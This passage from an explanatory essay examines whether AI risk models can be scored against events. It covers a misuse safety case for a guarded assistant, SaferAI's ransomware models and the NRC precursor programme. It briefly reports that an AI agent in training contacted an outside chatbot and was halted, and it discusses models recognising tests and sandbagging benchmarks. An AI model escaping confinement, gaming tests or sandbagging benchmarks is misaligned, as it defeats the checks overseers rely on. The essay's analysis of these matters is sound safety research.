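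In the fourth equation, $r$ is a number of requests, $Q$ is the number a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant, and $E(r)$ is the extra time the safeguards add over $r$ requests. An attacker who would have reached a given chance of success after time $r/Q$ now reaches it $E(r)$ later. Because $E(r)$ varies from one tester to another, the developer has to average over it.

The second equation above corrects what looks like a mistake. Clymer and colleagues print the unguarded curve $p_{\text{pre}}$, but their definitions require $p_{\text{none}}$. With the printed curve, the model would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so the uplift could never be positive. Even with a weak safeguard, the model would show no increase in risk from before AI.

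### One surveyed number in an invented case

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, an attacker who keeps going long enough has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. If every attacker kept going that long, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, so each percentage point in the share of attackers willing to keep going adds one expected death a year.

Without AI, the task takes 50 weeks, and 1% of attackers would spend that long. An unguarded assistant cuts it to 30 weeks, and 4% would spend that long. At five requests a week, an attacker makes 150 requests in those 30 weeks. The red team finds that the safeguards add 10 weeks over 150 requests, so the guarded task takes 40 weeks, and 2% of attackers would spend that long.

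| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers willing | Deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 1% | 1 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 4% | 4 | 3 |
| Guarded assistant | 40 | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Guarded assistant, 1.1% stated | 40 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The last two rows use the same test results. If the developer states that 1.1% of attackers would spend 40 weeks, rather than 2%, the estimated added harm falls from 1 death a year to 0.1. The share of the assistant's added harm that the safeguards appear to remove rises from 67% to 97%. With a threshold of half a death a year, the developer could release the assistant under the 1.1% estimate but not under the 2% estimate.

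The developer would need much stronger safeguards to reach 0.1 honestly. If the share of attackers willing to continue falls evenly from 2% at 40 weeks to 1% at 50, the safeguards would have to add 19 weeks instead of 10. Requiring coherent estimates doesn't prevent the developer from misstating these percentages instead, since coherence requires only that at least as many attackers would spend 40 weeks as would spend 50. The developer could even state 1% for both and claim no added harm.

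It would take a very long time to correct the 1.1% figure by observing attempts. The added harm comes entirely from attackers who would persist for 40 weeks but not for 50, and in this example there is one such attacker every ten years. Even if somebody could record how long every attacker was willing to persist, it would take about 100 years on average, at ten attempts a year, for the record to favour 2% over 1.1% by 20 to 1.

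### Which inputs anyone could check

The safeguard is the best-tested part of this model. Most of what surrounds it comes from surveys of experts.

| Input | Source in the safety case | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Time the safeguards add, $E(r)$ | Red-team test | Experiment, repeated after release |
| Time lost to account bans | Separate test, plus judgement about illegal methods | Experiment, in part |
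| Request rate, $Q$ | Experts, using capability tests | Experiment |
| Success with an unguarded assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | Experts, using capability tests | Experiments on single steps, judgement for the whole task |
| Success without AI, $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Experts | Experiments on single steps, judgement for the whole task |
| Attempts per year, $a$ | Experts | Judgement, with detected attempts as a minimum |
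| Attackers' persistence, $f_T(t)$ | Experts | Judgement |
| Damage per success, $D$ | Experts | Judgement |

None of these can be scored as the model stands, although the hypothetical developer collects suitable data. Its classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, log every incident they block, but the model has no input for a count from those logs.

A small change could make the safeguard test scorable. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps testing after release and estimates the risk a month ahead. If the developer also had to forecast how many hours testers would need in the coming month, a regulator could score twelve forecasts a year. This would reward honesty about $E(r)$, which is already the hardest input to misstate, but would leave the 1.1% unscored.

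Developers do learn something about real attackers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse (Anthropic, 2026). A full count of such cases would set a minimum for $a$, since there can't be fewer attempts than the company detected. If a developer estimated 10 attempts a year but detected 15 in one year, it would have to raise its estimate.

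The same records contain much less information about how long attackers would persist. A developer bans the attackers it finds, so its record of each one ends at the ban. Someone banned in the third week might have given up in the fourth or continued for a year. The records would contain many short attempts and almost no information about who would last 40 weeks.

### Whether the testers resemble attackers

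The safety case needs testers who are at least as capable as novice attackers and who try just as hard. Weak or bored testers take longer, which increases the measured delay and makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Clymer and colleagues use pay and selection to keep testers motivated. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only for requests they get the model to answer. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. No tester should hold shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the tests go well and the release goes ahead.

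The rules of the test also favour the testers. They may pick the easiest requests first, while an attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. They learn the grade of each answer they submit, while an attacker may waste weeks on a wrong one. They have at least the resources and information a novice would have. The developer also hides the test requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody tunes the safeguards to the test.

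These are sensible precautions, and they probably make the typical tester better than the typical novice. But typical novices cause little of the harm in this model. In the invented case, 98% of attackers give up before the 40 weeks are over, and the remaining 2% cause the deaths. People that determined may also be unusually skilled. If safeguards delayed them by 5 weeks instead of 10, a test that compared averages would not detect this.

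The developer also chooses the testers and sets their pay. It could hire mediocre testers, offer small bonuses, and report the results accurately. A regulator that checked only the arithmetic and the test records would find nothing wrong, so it would also need to see the contracts.

Another problem is that far more people will look for weaknesses after release than before it, and one of them may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues respond with continued testing and a rule that the developer must correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. They test whether a month is soon enough with a simulation in which attempts start at random times and the safeguards suddenly stop working completely. In their example run, the annual risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves the developer time to act. But the three months come from the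 same surveyed inputs, and the time would be shorter if attackers worked faster. Clymer and colleagues do not resolve the problem for harms that an attacker could carry out within days.

The tested safeguards must also be the ones in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing a filter does not cover chats that never reach it, though contractors may be unlikely attackers. If one attacker in ten in the invented case found an unguarded route, the share willing to finish would rise from 2% to 2.2%, and the added harm from 1 death a year to 1.2.

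Finally, the safety case depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. The safety case argued in 2025 that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument needs new evidence for newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

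### Choosing inputs that overstate the risk

Clymer and colleagues don't claim that their model is realistic. They list six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative assumption is one that errs towards too much risk. The six are:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over time.
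- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one.
- Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The developer can easily make some of these conservative. If nobody knows how many answers a day an attacker can use, the developer can assume a high number. It can also assume a high value for the damage $D$, since doubling $D$ doubles the added harm.

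Persistence is harder to assess, because the final figure is the difference in harm between a world with the AI and one without it. Suppose the experts decide that attackers are far more determined than in the table, so that 5% would spend 50 weeks and 5.5% would spend 40. The added harm falls from 1 death a year to 0.5, even though the assumption seems pessimistic, because most of these attackers would have carried on without AI. A high estimate of $p_{\text{none}}$ has a similar effect. A developer could therefore lower its estimate of added harm by making attackers look more dangerous, and a reviewer who checked only for optimistic assumptions would miss this.

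A subtler difficulty is that the equations use the same number of attempts, $a$, with and without the assistant, but a helpful assistant might tempt more people to try. If there are 10 attempts a year without the assistant and 12 with it, the guarded world has 2.4 deaths a year, 1.4 more than without the assistant. Putting 12 into both equations gives an increase of only 1.2. To get 1.4, the developer would have to put in 14, and to know that, it would need a fair idea of how many more people would try because of the assistant.

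Whether attacks succeed independently matters more for the worst year than for the yearly average. A shared-cause failure can occur when one person publishes a weakness that helps every attacker at once. The expected harm may look modest even if most of it comes from rare years in which several attacks succeed.

So the reply is right in principle, but it shifts the burden to whoever decides what counts as conservative. The only evidence the safety case lists for the six assumptions and the surveyed inputs is expert assessment. A developer that picks the experts has a good deal of influence over the answer.

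Clymer and colleagues also worry that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. For example, if the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success were each doubled, the added harm would be eight times as large, rising from 1 death a year to 8. The researchers call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally better than none. It does at least show which guess matters most, which in the invented case is how many attackers would give up between the 40th week and the 50th.

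### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

The arguments that the largest developers published in 2026 are less numerical than this model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September, says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing runs that train OpenAI's most advanced models by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

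OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes several layers of protection, including training models to behave as intended, confining them during research, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what they do. The main figures in a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), are response times. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, an AI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours.

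A regulator could score the 35-second figure by ordering halts at random moments and timing them. But that figure only covers the time after the order, and in September most of the delay came after the monitor had raised the alarm. The company could also forecast the time from escape to halt, and the regulator could compare the forecast with later incidents. Only detected incidents would count, as with the filter bypasses in the earlier example.

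An experiment could estimate the share of escapes that monitoring misses, which is a safeguard failure probability. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI already has its strongest models continually test the confinement. If some of those tests also check the monitors, OpenAI may have the data to state a miss rate.

After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers, which are independent according to the same account. There is still reason to test the layers together, because in July one weakness defeated two barriers when a single internal service let supposedly isolated agents exchange messages and connect to the internet.

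OpenAI also puts numbers on severity. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This definition sets how severe an incident must be to count, but it includes no estimate of how often such incidents happen, so it can't be checked against events.

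Anthropic publishes regular assessments under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first Risk Report under the current version came out in February 2026 and the next in August. The August report uses a series of claims, graded in words, to make its case on misalignment, meaning AI models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic rates severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

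These two claims work like the steps of a decomposed risk model, but readers have to supply the numbers. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards don't contain it. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which leaves a 5% chance. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting risks differ by a factor of 20.

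Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Webull reports that the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. Clymer and colleagues recommend this kind of conservative choice, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making it. But a year without a catastrophe would fit either rating. To make the rating even partly scorable, Anthropic would have to attach a probability to it and forecast how often some more frequent event will happen, such as its monitors catching a model getting around a control.

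Some of the numbers in Anthropic's reports come from tests that an outsider could repeat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes a result of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Such a number measures what a model can do, and estimating a probability of harm from it takes several more steps. The August report's evaluations of its automated monitoring are closer to what a regulator needs, because staged cases could show how often the monitors miss something.

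Anthropic relies partly on outside review for the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) published a review and later updated it, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. Reviewers can thus get a developer to change its argument without waiting for events, but they have no record of outcomes to settle a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

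## Risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime should be the easiest field in which to score a risk model, because attacks happen daily and companies regularly lose money to them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to build such models, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. Both papers come from SaferAI, a nonprofit, and outside specialists contributed to the second. Several of the numbers in these models could be checked against real events, but it would be hard to check how much damage AI adds, the number a developer has most reason to understate.

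### From a benchmark score to annual damage

The method has six steps:

1. The researchers choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they model nine scenarios.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They then split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and encrypting its files.
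3. They estimate each number for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. They choose tests that indicate what an AI model can do. The cyber models use Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of tasks built on real software flaws.
5. Experts estimate what each number would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
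6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each number from that number's range of uncertainty, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for annual damage.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the fifth step with Cybench and found that the language models of the time gave attackers a slight advantage.

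The fifth step depends heavily on who makes the estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they tried both methods, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the model's. A developer that wanted a low estimate could therefore choose the language model.

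Turning a benchmark result into a level of ability also takes some judgement. The researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the closest total that doesn't exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. If they had used the hardest task it had solved, they would have put its level at 41. AI models have improved a lot since that study, and once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

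### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario that the human experts estimated, a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web software. The gang steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues give these baseline values:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
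| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
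| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Each percentage is the chance of success given that the attack has got that far. The ransom figure already allows for the 70% of victims who refuse to pay.

Multiplying the most likely percentages gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would therefore succeed about 128 times a year, causing $104 million in damage at $815,000 per success.

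The total would be about $29,000 a year if every input took its low value and $16 billion if every input took its high value. The simulation gives a narrower range because independent draws are rarely all low or all high. A rough calculation that treats the inputs as independent still puts the top of the 90% range at about 150 times the bottom. About half of that uncertainty comes from the number of gangs.

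The number of gangs is itself calculated from a series of guesses. The researchers start from 700 affiliates, the people or groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and count 200 of them as ten-person gangs. They assume that 40% of these gangs attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that smaller group get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten. Their sources reported figures from 30% to 96% for measures related to the share that both steal and encrypt. Using 96% instead of 40% would give 22 gangs and more than double the estimated damage.

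The experts disagreed about what AI would change. Some expected it to save gangs a lot of time finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Others pointed out that a newcomer also needs money and a reputation, since LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A minority of very high values pulled the average of their combined estimates of total risk above the middle half of the range.

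Modest increases in several inputs can compound into a large increase in damage. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises the first three percentages in the table from 60%, 50% and 70% to 75%, 65% and 80%, and raises both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang by half. The chance of success rises to 11.9%, and annual damage more than quadruples, from $104 million to $435 million, although no input grows by more than half.

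The width of a range can matter as much as its most likely value. For quantities, the method uses a distribution with mean

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. With limits of 1 and 40 gangs and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. With limits of 8 and 12 it is 10, so an estimator can cut the expected damage by a quarter just by sounding more certain. Something like this happened by accident in two of the nine scenarios, where the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the language model, which gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

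### What public records could score

Some of these inputs would be easy to check with good records. If investigators recorded all 128 successful attacks and 30% of victims paid, they would see about 38 payments, give or take 10. One year of records would be enough to reject a claim that only 15% of victims pay. Ransom amounts can also be checked. LockBit's American victims paid $91 million over about 1,700 attacks between 2020 and 2023, or $53,000 per attack, about a third of the model's $165,000. The comparison is loose because those victims were of all sizes, but records sorted by firm size would make it fair.

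Attempts are much harder to count, because gangs don't publish their failures and firms often don't notice them. One source the researchers cite counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They calculate that this would mean 160,000 attempts a year for each person involved, whereas their model has 20. The larger count probably includes every malicious email or scan. A regulator would have to define an attempt before scoring forecasts of the number.

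Successes are easier to count than attempts, but the count gives only the product of the number of attempts and the success rate. The model's 200 attempts at 6.4% give about 13 successes per gang, and so would 1,000 attempts at 1.3%. The product is also uncertain, because the records suggest about three to six successes a year per affiliate, and an affiliate could be one person or a whole gang. Murray and colleagues mostly read the figure as per person, which implies 30 or more successes a year for a gang of ten. If an affiliate is a whole gang, the figure is three to six per gang.

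Requiring coherence would have caught one mistake here. The researchers chose 200 attempts after three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. The second and third assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate, those two calculations would have given about 550 and 625. The researchers could restore coherence by changing either the number of attempts or the success rate, but the records wouldn't show which one to change.

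Software flaws are a better example of a count and a conditional probability that can both be observed. Suppose that organisations that track flaws record 100,000 in a year, twice as many as the year before, and that attackers exploit 1.4% of them, the same share as before. Those 1,400 exploited flaws are enough to estimate the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who had expected the number of exploited flaws to stay the same while recorded flaws doubled would have forecast a share of 0.7%, which is clearly inconsistent with the observed 1.4%.

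Even figures like these would need careful interpretation. Attackers would have had little time to exploit flaws recorded late in the year, and undetected exploitation wouldn't be counted. The share of flaws that attackers used also differs from the share with ready-made attack code, which was 0.77% in 2023 by a count that Murray and colleagues cite. And since defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, a rise in recorded flaws wouldn't show how much AI had helped attackers.

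### How much of the damage comes from AI

As in the misuse safety case, the developer has to estimate how much damage AI adds but can observe only the total. Most data on the baseline, the damage attackers would do without AI, come from the years before attackers widely used AI. These data go out of date as police break up gangs and firms improve their defences. Once most attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe the baseline.

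Suppose the damage in this scenario reaches $300 million in some future year. If the baseline is $104 million, AI added $196 million. A developer that argued for a baseline of $280 million could accept the same total and say that AI added only $20 million.

Murray and colleagues write that AI models and attack statistics are changing together, which makes it hard to trace a change in attacks to one level of AI ability. Even so, they predict in one of their risk models that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, by enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. This prediction could be scored if they stated the size of the rise and a date. They also hope to register predictions ahead of uplift studies, which could test individual steps in their models.

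Accounting for safeguards would add another number that can't be checked against losses. The nine models assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, either by getting around its refusals or by using a modified model whose weights anyone can download. Murray and colleagues say that a developer could include the probability that an attacker obtains this access as a multiplier, but they leave it out because attackers can still defeat most safeguards.

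In the invented case above, AI without safeguards added $331 million of damage. A developer that put the probability of access at 10% would report $33 million of added damage, and one that put it at 1% would report $3.3 million. Total damage would then be $137 million or $107 million. The baseline is so uncertain that nobody could use annual losses to distinguish the two estimates, even though cyberattacks cause losses all the time.

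### One AI model that helps at every step

Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers have a capable AI model and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 60%, and multiplying five of these gives 7.8%. The true rate is the average over the two groups:

$$\frac{0.9^5+0.3^5}{2}\approx 29.6\%.$$

The product is too low because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the ones with the capable AI model. They therefore have a 75% chance of passing the second step, and those who reach the fifth have an 89% chance of passing it. Both totals are consistent with an average of 60% at each step, since the Fréchet bounds allow any total from 0 to 60%.

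The SaferAI method deals with part of this. Experts estimate the chance of each step given success at the previous one, and their estimates are tied to the AI model's benchmark score. This works if the experts actually picture the attackers who have got that far. The method leaves out other connections. For example, more gangs will probably try an attack once it succeeds more often. Murray and colleagues name two standard remedies, adding a shared cause to the model or using a mathematical function that links the inputs, but they chose not to use the more advanced one, for simplicity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) says that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependencies like these.

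Estimates that use the same benchmark score will all be too low if testers fail to bring out what an AI model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that a parameter for this possibility would matter more than any other.

### Scenarios left out

A developer can also lower its total by leaving out a scenario, and checking the remaining numbers won't reveal the omission. Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past. They also set to zero the term that normally represents routes to success the model doesn't describe. They defend this choice for a forecast of the next 12 months, when they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk. The ransomware scenario's $104 million is about a thousandth of $100 billion, and estimates of the world's annual losses to cybercrime are several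 times $100 billion.

Reviewers seem better at spotting wrong numbers than missing ones. The SaferAI team deliberately falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is a good result, but it comes from a single reviewer.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when whole branches are missing from a fault tree. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major branches, including the ignition system. They put 14% under "all other problems", but should have put about 47% there to account for the missing branches. Experienced mechanics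 also failed to notice much of what was missing.

A regulator could make each developer forecast the share of next year's serious AI-assisted attacks that will fit none of the scenarios in its risk model. If a developer forecast 5% and investigators found that 40 of 100 attacks fitted none, the developer would have to extend the model. This check would reveal missing scenarios that happen often, but not a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

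### Asking for the total instead

A simpler approach is to show experts a new AI model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. They can allow for effects that a fixed chain of steps ignores, such as attackers crowding into a profitable kind of attack, firms improving their defences after losing money, and the easiest targets running out. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model with one fixed structure hides that disagreement.

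Murray and colleagues accept part of this. They write that splitting a question into smaller ones will inevitably miss some possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might have included. But they reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, because an expert who estimates a total has to keep many factors in mind at once. Two experts who give different totals may also be imagining different attacks. And defenders can see from the separate steps where the risk comes from.

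For common attacks, a few years of losses could show which approach predicts better. But another of the nine scenarios is an attack on the American power grid that cuts off about a million customers, and there is no yearly record of such losses to test the total against. The method also relies on experts' estimates of average damage, which Murray and colleagues say probably understate the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

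A regulator could ask for both kinds of estimate and require them to agree. If outside experts estimated the annual damage at $500 million and the developer's estimates for each step multiplied to $100 million, the developer would have to explain the gap. The requirement would be much weaker if the developer supplied both figures, because it could choose a low total and then adjust its estimate for a step that nobody observes until the two matched.

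## Nuclear power: precursors checked against reactor risk studies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compared precursors with risk models since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor's core melted. In 1978, a review of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had recommended that analysts study real events with the same methods as imagined accidents. Although the programme doesn't score anyone's forecasts, it shows how much a regulator can learn about the chance of a rare accident from a good count of precursors.

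### From an event report to a probability

The law requires plant operators to report any failure or degradation of a safety function, and any departure from the terms of the plant's licence. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, compliance is "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe.

Contractors screen the reports for events such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, which eliminates about 85% of them. NRC analysts adjust a model of the plant to match each remaining event and calculate a conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the event would have led to severe damage to the reactor's fuel. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

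The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2020). The latest significant precursor listed there dates from 2002, when inspections at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a badly degraded reactor vessel head and other faults. Analysts put the chance of core damage in that case at six in a thousand.

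For events that disturb a running reactor, the lower threshold also depends on the plant. It is either one in a million or the model's probability of core damage after a lasting loss of the normal cooling route, whichever is higher. In 2024 a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 counted as a precursor, with a core damage probability of four in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana, at six in a million, did not count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

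In the calculation, analysts set whatever failed in the event to "failed". They assume that whatever worked, or was never needed, could have failed with its usual probability, which in most cases comes from the model. An earlier version of the description, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008), calls this a "failure memory" approach.

### The Browns Ferry fire

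On 22 March 1975 a cable fire at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, disabled much of the equipment that cooled the plant's first reactor. The staff could either pump water into the reactor at high pressure or open relief valves to lower the pressure and then use low-pressure pumps.

*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that the second route was unavailable at first because the relief valves needed compressed air and a valve in the air line had failed shut. Staff took three and a half hours to bypass the failed valve. The low-pressure pumps could then supply water, and the core survived.

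*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first study, assessed how close this was to core damage. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a safety body that the industry runs, gave a different answer.

| Step that could have failed | First precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping water in at high pressure | 100% | 5% |
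| Lowering the pressure | 25% | 6% |
| Pumping water in at low pressure | 10% | 1% |

Core damage required the first step to fail and then either the second or the third. The two sets of numbers give

$$1.0\times(0.25+0.75\times0.10)=0.325$$
$$0.05\times(0.06+0.94\times0.01)\approx0.0035.$$

The first study's full estimate was 0.39. The estimate from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was below 0.0036, more than a hundred times lower. Part of the first study's estimate probably comes from failures of long-term cooling, which INPO left out.

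The two groups used similar event trees for the same well-documented fire. Much of the gap between their results came from their judgements of whether staff could have restored equipment in time. The first study used a simple rule that gave failures a 90% chance of repair if staff could easily correct them from the control room, 50% if staff had to repair them on the spot, and no chance if the repair was any harder. Basin and colleagues sketch a more detailed tree that includes more ways of restoring the high-pressure pumps and would have given yet another answer.

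### One accident in 432 reactor-years

Minarick and Kukielka's team screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 of them in detail and selected 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had a conditional probability of about one in a thousand or more. To estimate how often severe core damage should occur, the team in essence added up the conditional probabilities $p_i$ and divided by the $T=432$ reactor-years of operation:

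$$\hat f=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i.$$

Estimates ranged from 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, depending on the assumptions. Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3 × 10⁻³. Ignoring the other precursors and dividing the one real accident, Three Mile Island, by 432 reactor-years gives the same figure.

The Reactor Safety Study's 1975 figure was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, which is 46 times lower than the precursor figure. It is a median estimate for core melt, while the precursor figure is for severe core damage, which includes less serious accidents. Duke Power, a reactor operator, argued that the two measures differ by about a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about a factor of five.

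A single accident is also weak evidence about the true rate. One accident in 432 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻² per reactor-year, and the Reactor Safety Study's figure is only just outside it. According to the preface to the 1982 report, the report's own estimate could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high.

The two studies' estimates were closer for quantities that plants could observe. For many of the rates at which faults started and safety systems failed when needed, the estimates were within a factor of ten. One exception was auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply that carries heat away when the main supply stops. The precursor study put its chance of failure at 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the Reactor Safety Study put it at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about thirty times lower. More than half of the failures used to calculate the higher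 figure happened at plants whose backup systems an NRC study had ranked as fairly reliable.

In that case, events tested a safeguard's failure probability, as staged attacks could for an AI developer's monitor. This was possible because operators regularly start these systems to see whether they work, but the estimate was still based on only eight events.

### The industry's factor of 30

INPO had an industry team review the report and concluded in September 1982 that the report's estimate was 30 times too high. It objected that the event trees left out equipment that could have stopped an accident, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. INPO also wanted the estimate to account for the improvements that plants had made since Three Mile Island.

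Minogue (1983), the NRC's director of research, replied in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, addressed to a colleague. He wrote that INPO had apparently reached 30 by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining probabilities. Many of the remaining precursors were equipment faults with no accident under way, which he thought should not be counted in the sum. When his staff compared the two sets of frequencies on the same basis, INPO's were four to seven times lower. INPO had also averaged Three Mile Island over some 1,500 reactor-years by including later years and foreign plants, but it had not looked for precursors in that added experience.

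The operators were right about some individual events. Dairyland Power showed that the analysts had misunderstood the cooling systems at its La Crosse plant. In response, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the study for the NRC, admitted errors in three event trees. Its estimate for one precursor, which had ranked among the worst events of the decade, fell from 0.018 to 0.00012, a factor of 150.

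But INPO's probability was lower than the study's for every reassessed event except one. Basin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to systematic bias from each group's habits of judgement. They were hardly neutral, because they worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees.

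### Counting the same accident more than once

Another dispute was about the sum. In an invented example, a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generator is out of order 1% of the time, and the core is damaged whenever both happen at once. The true rate is then one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.
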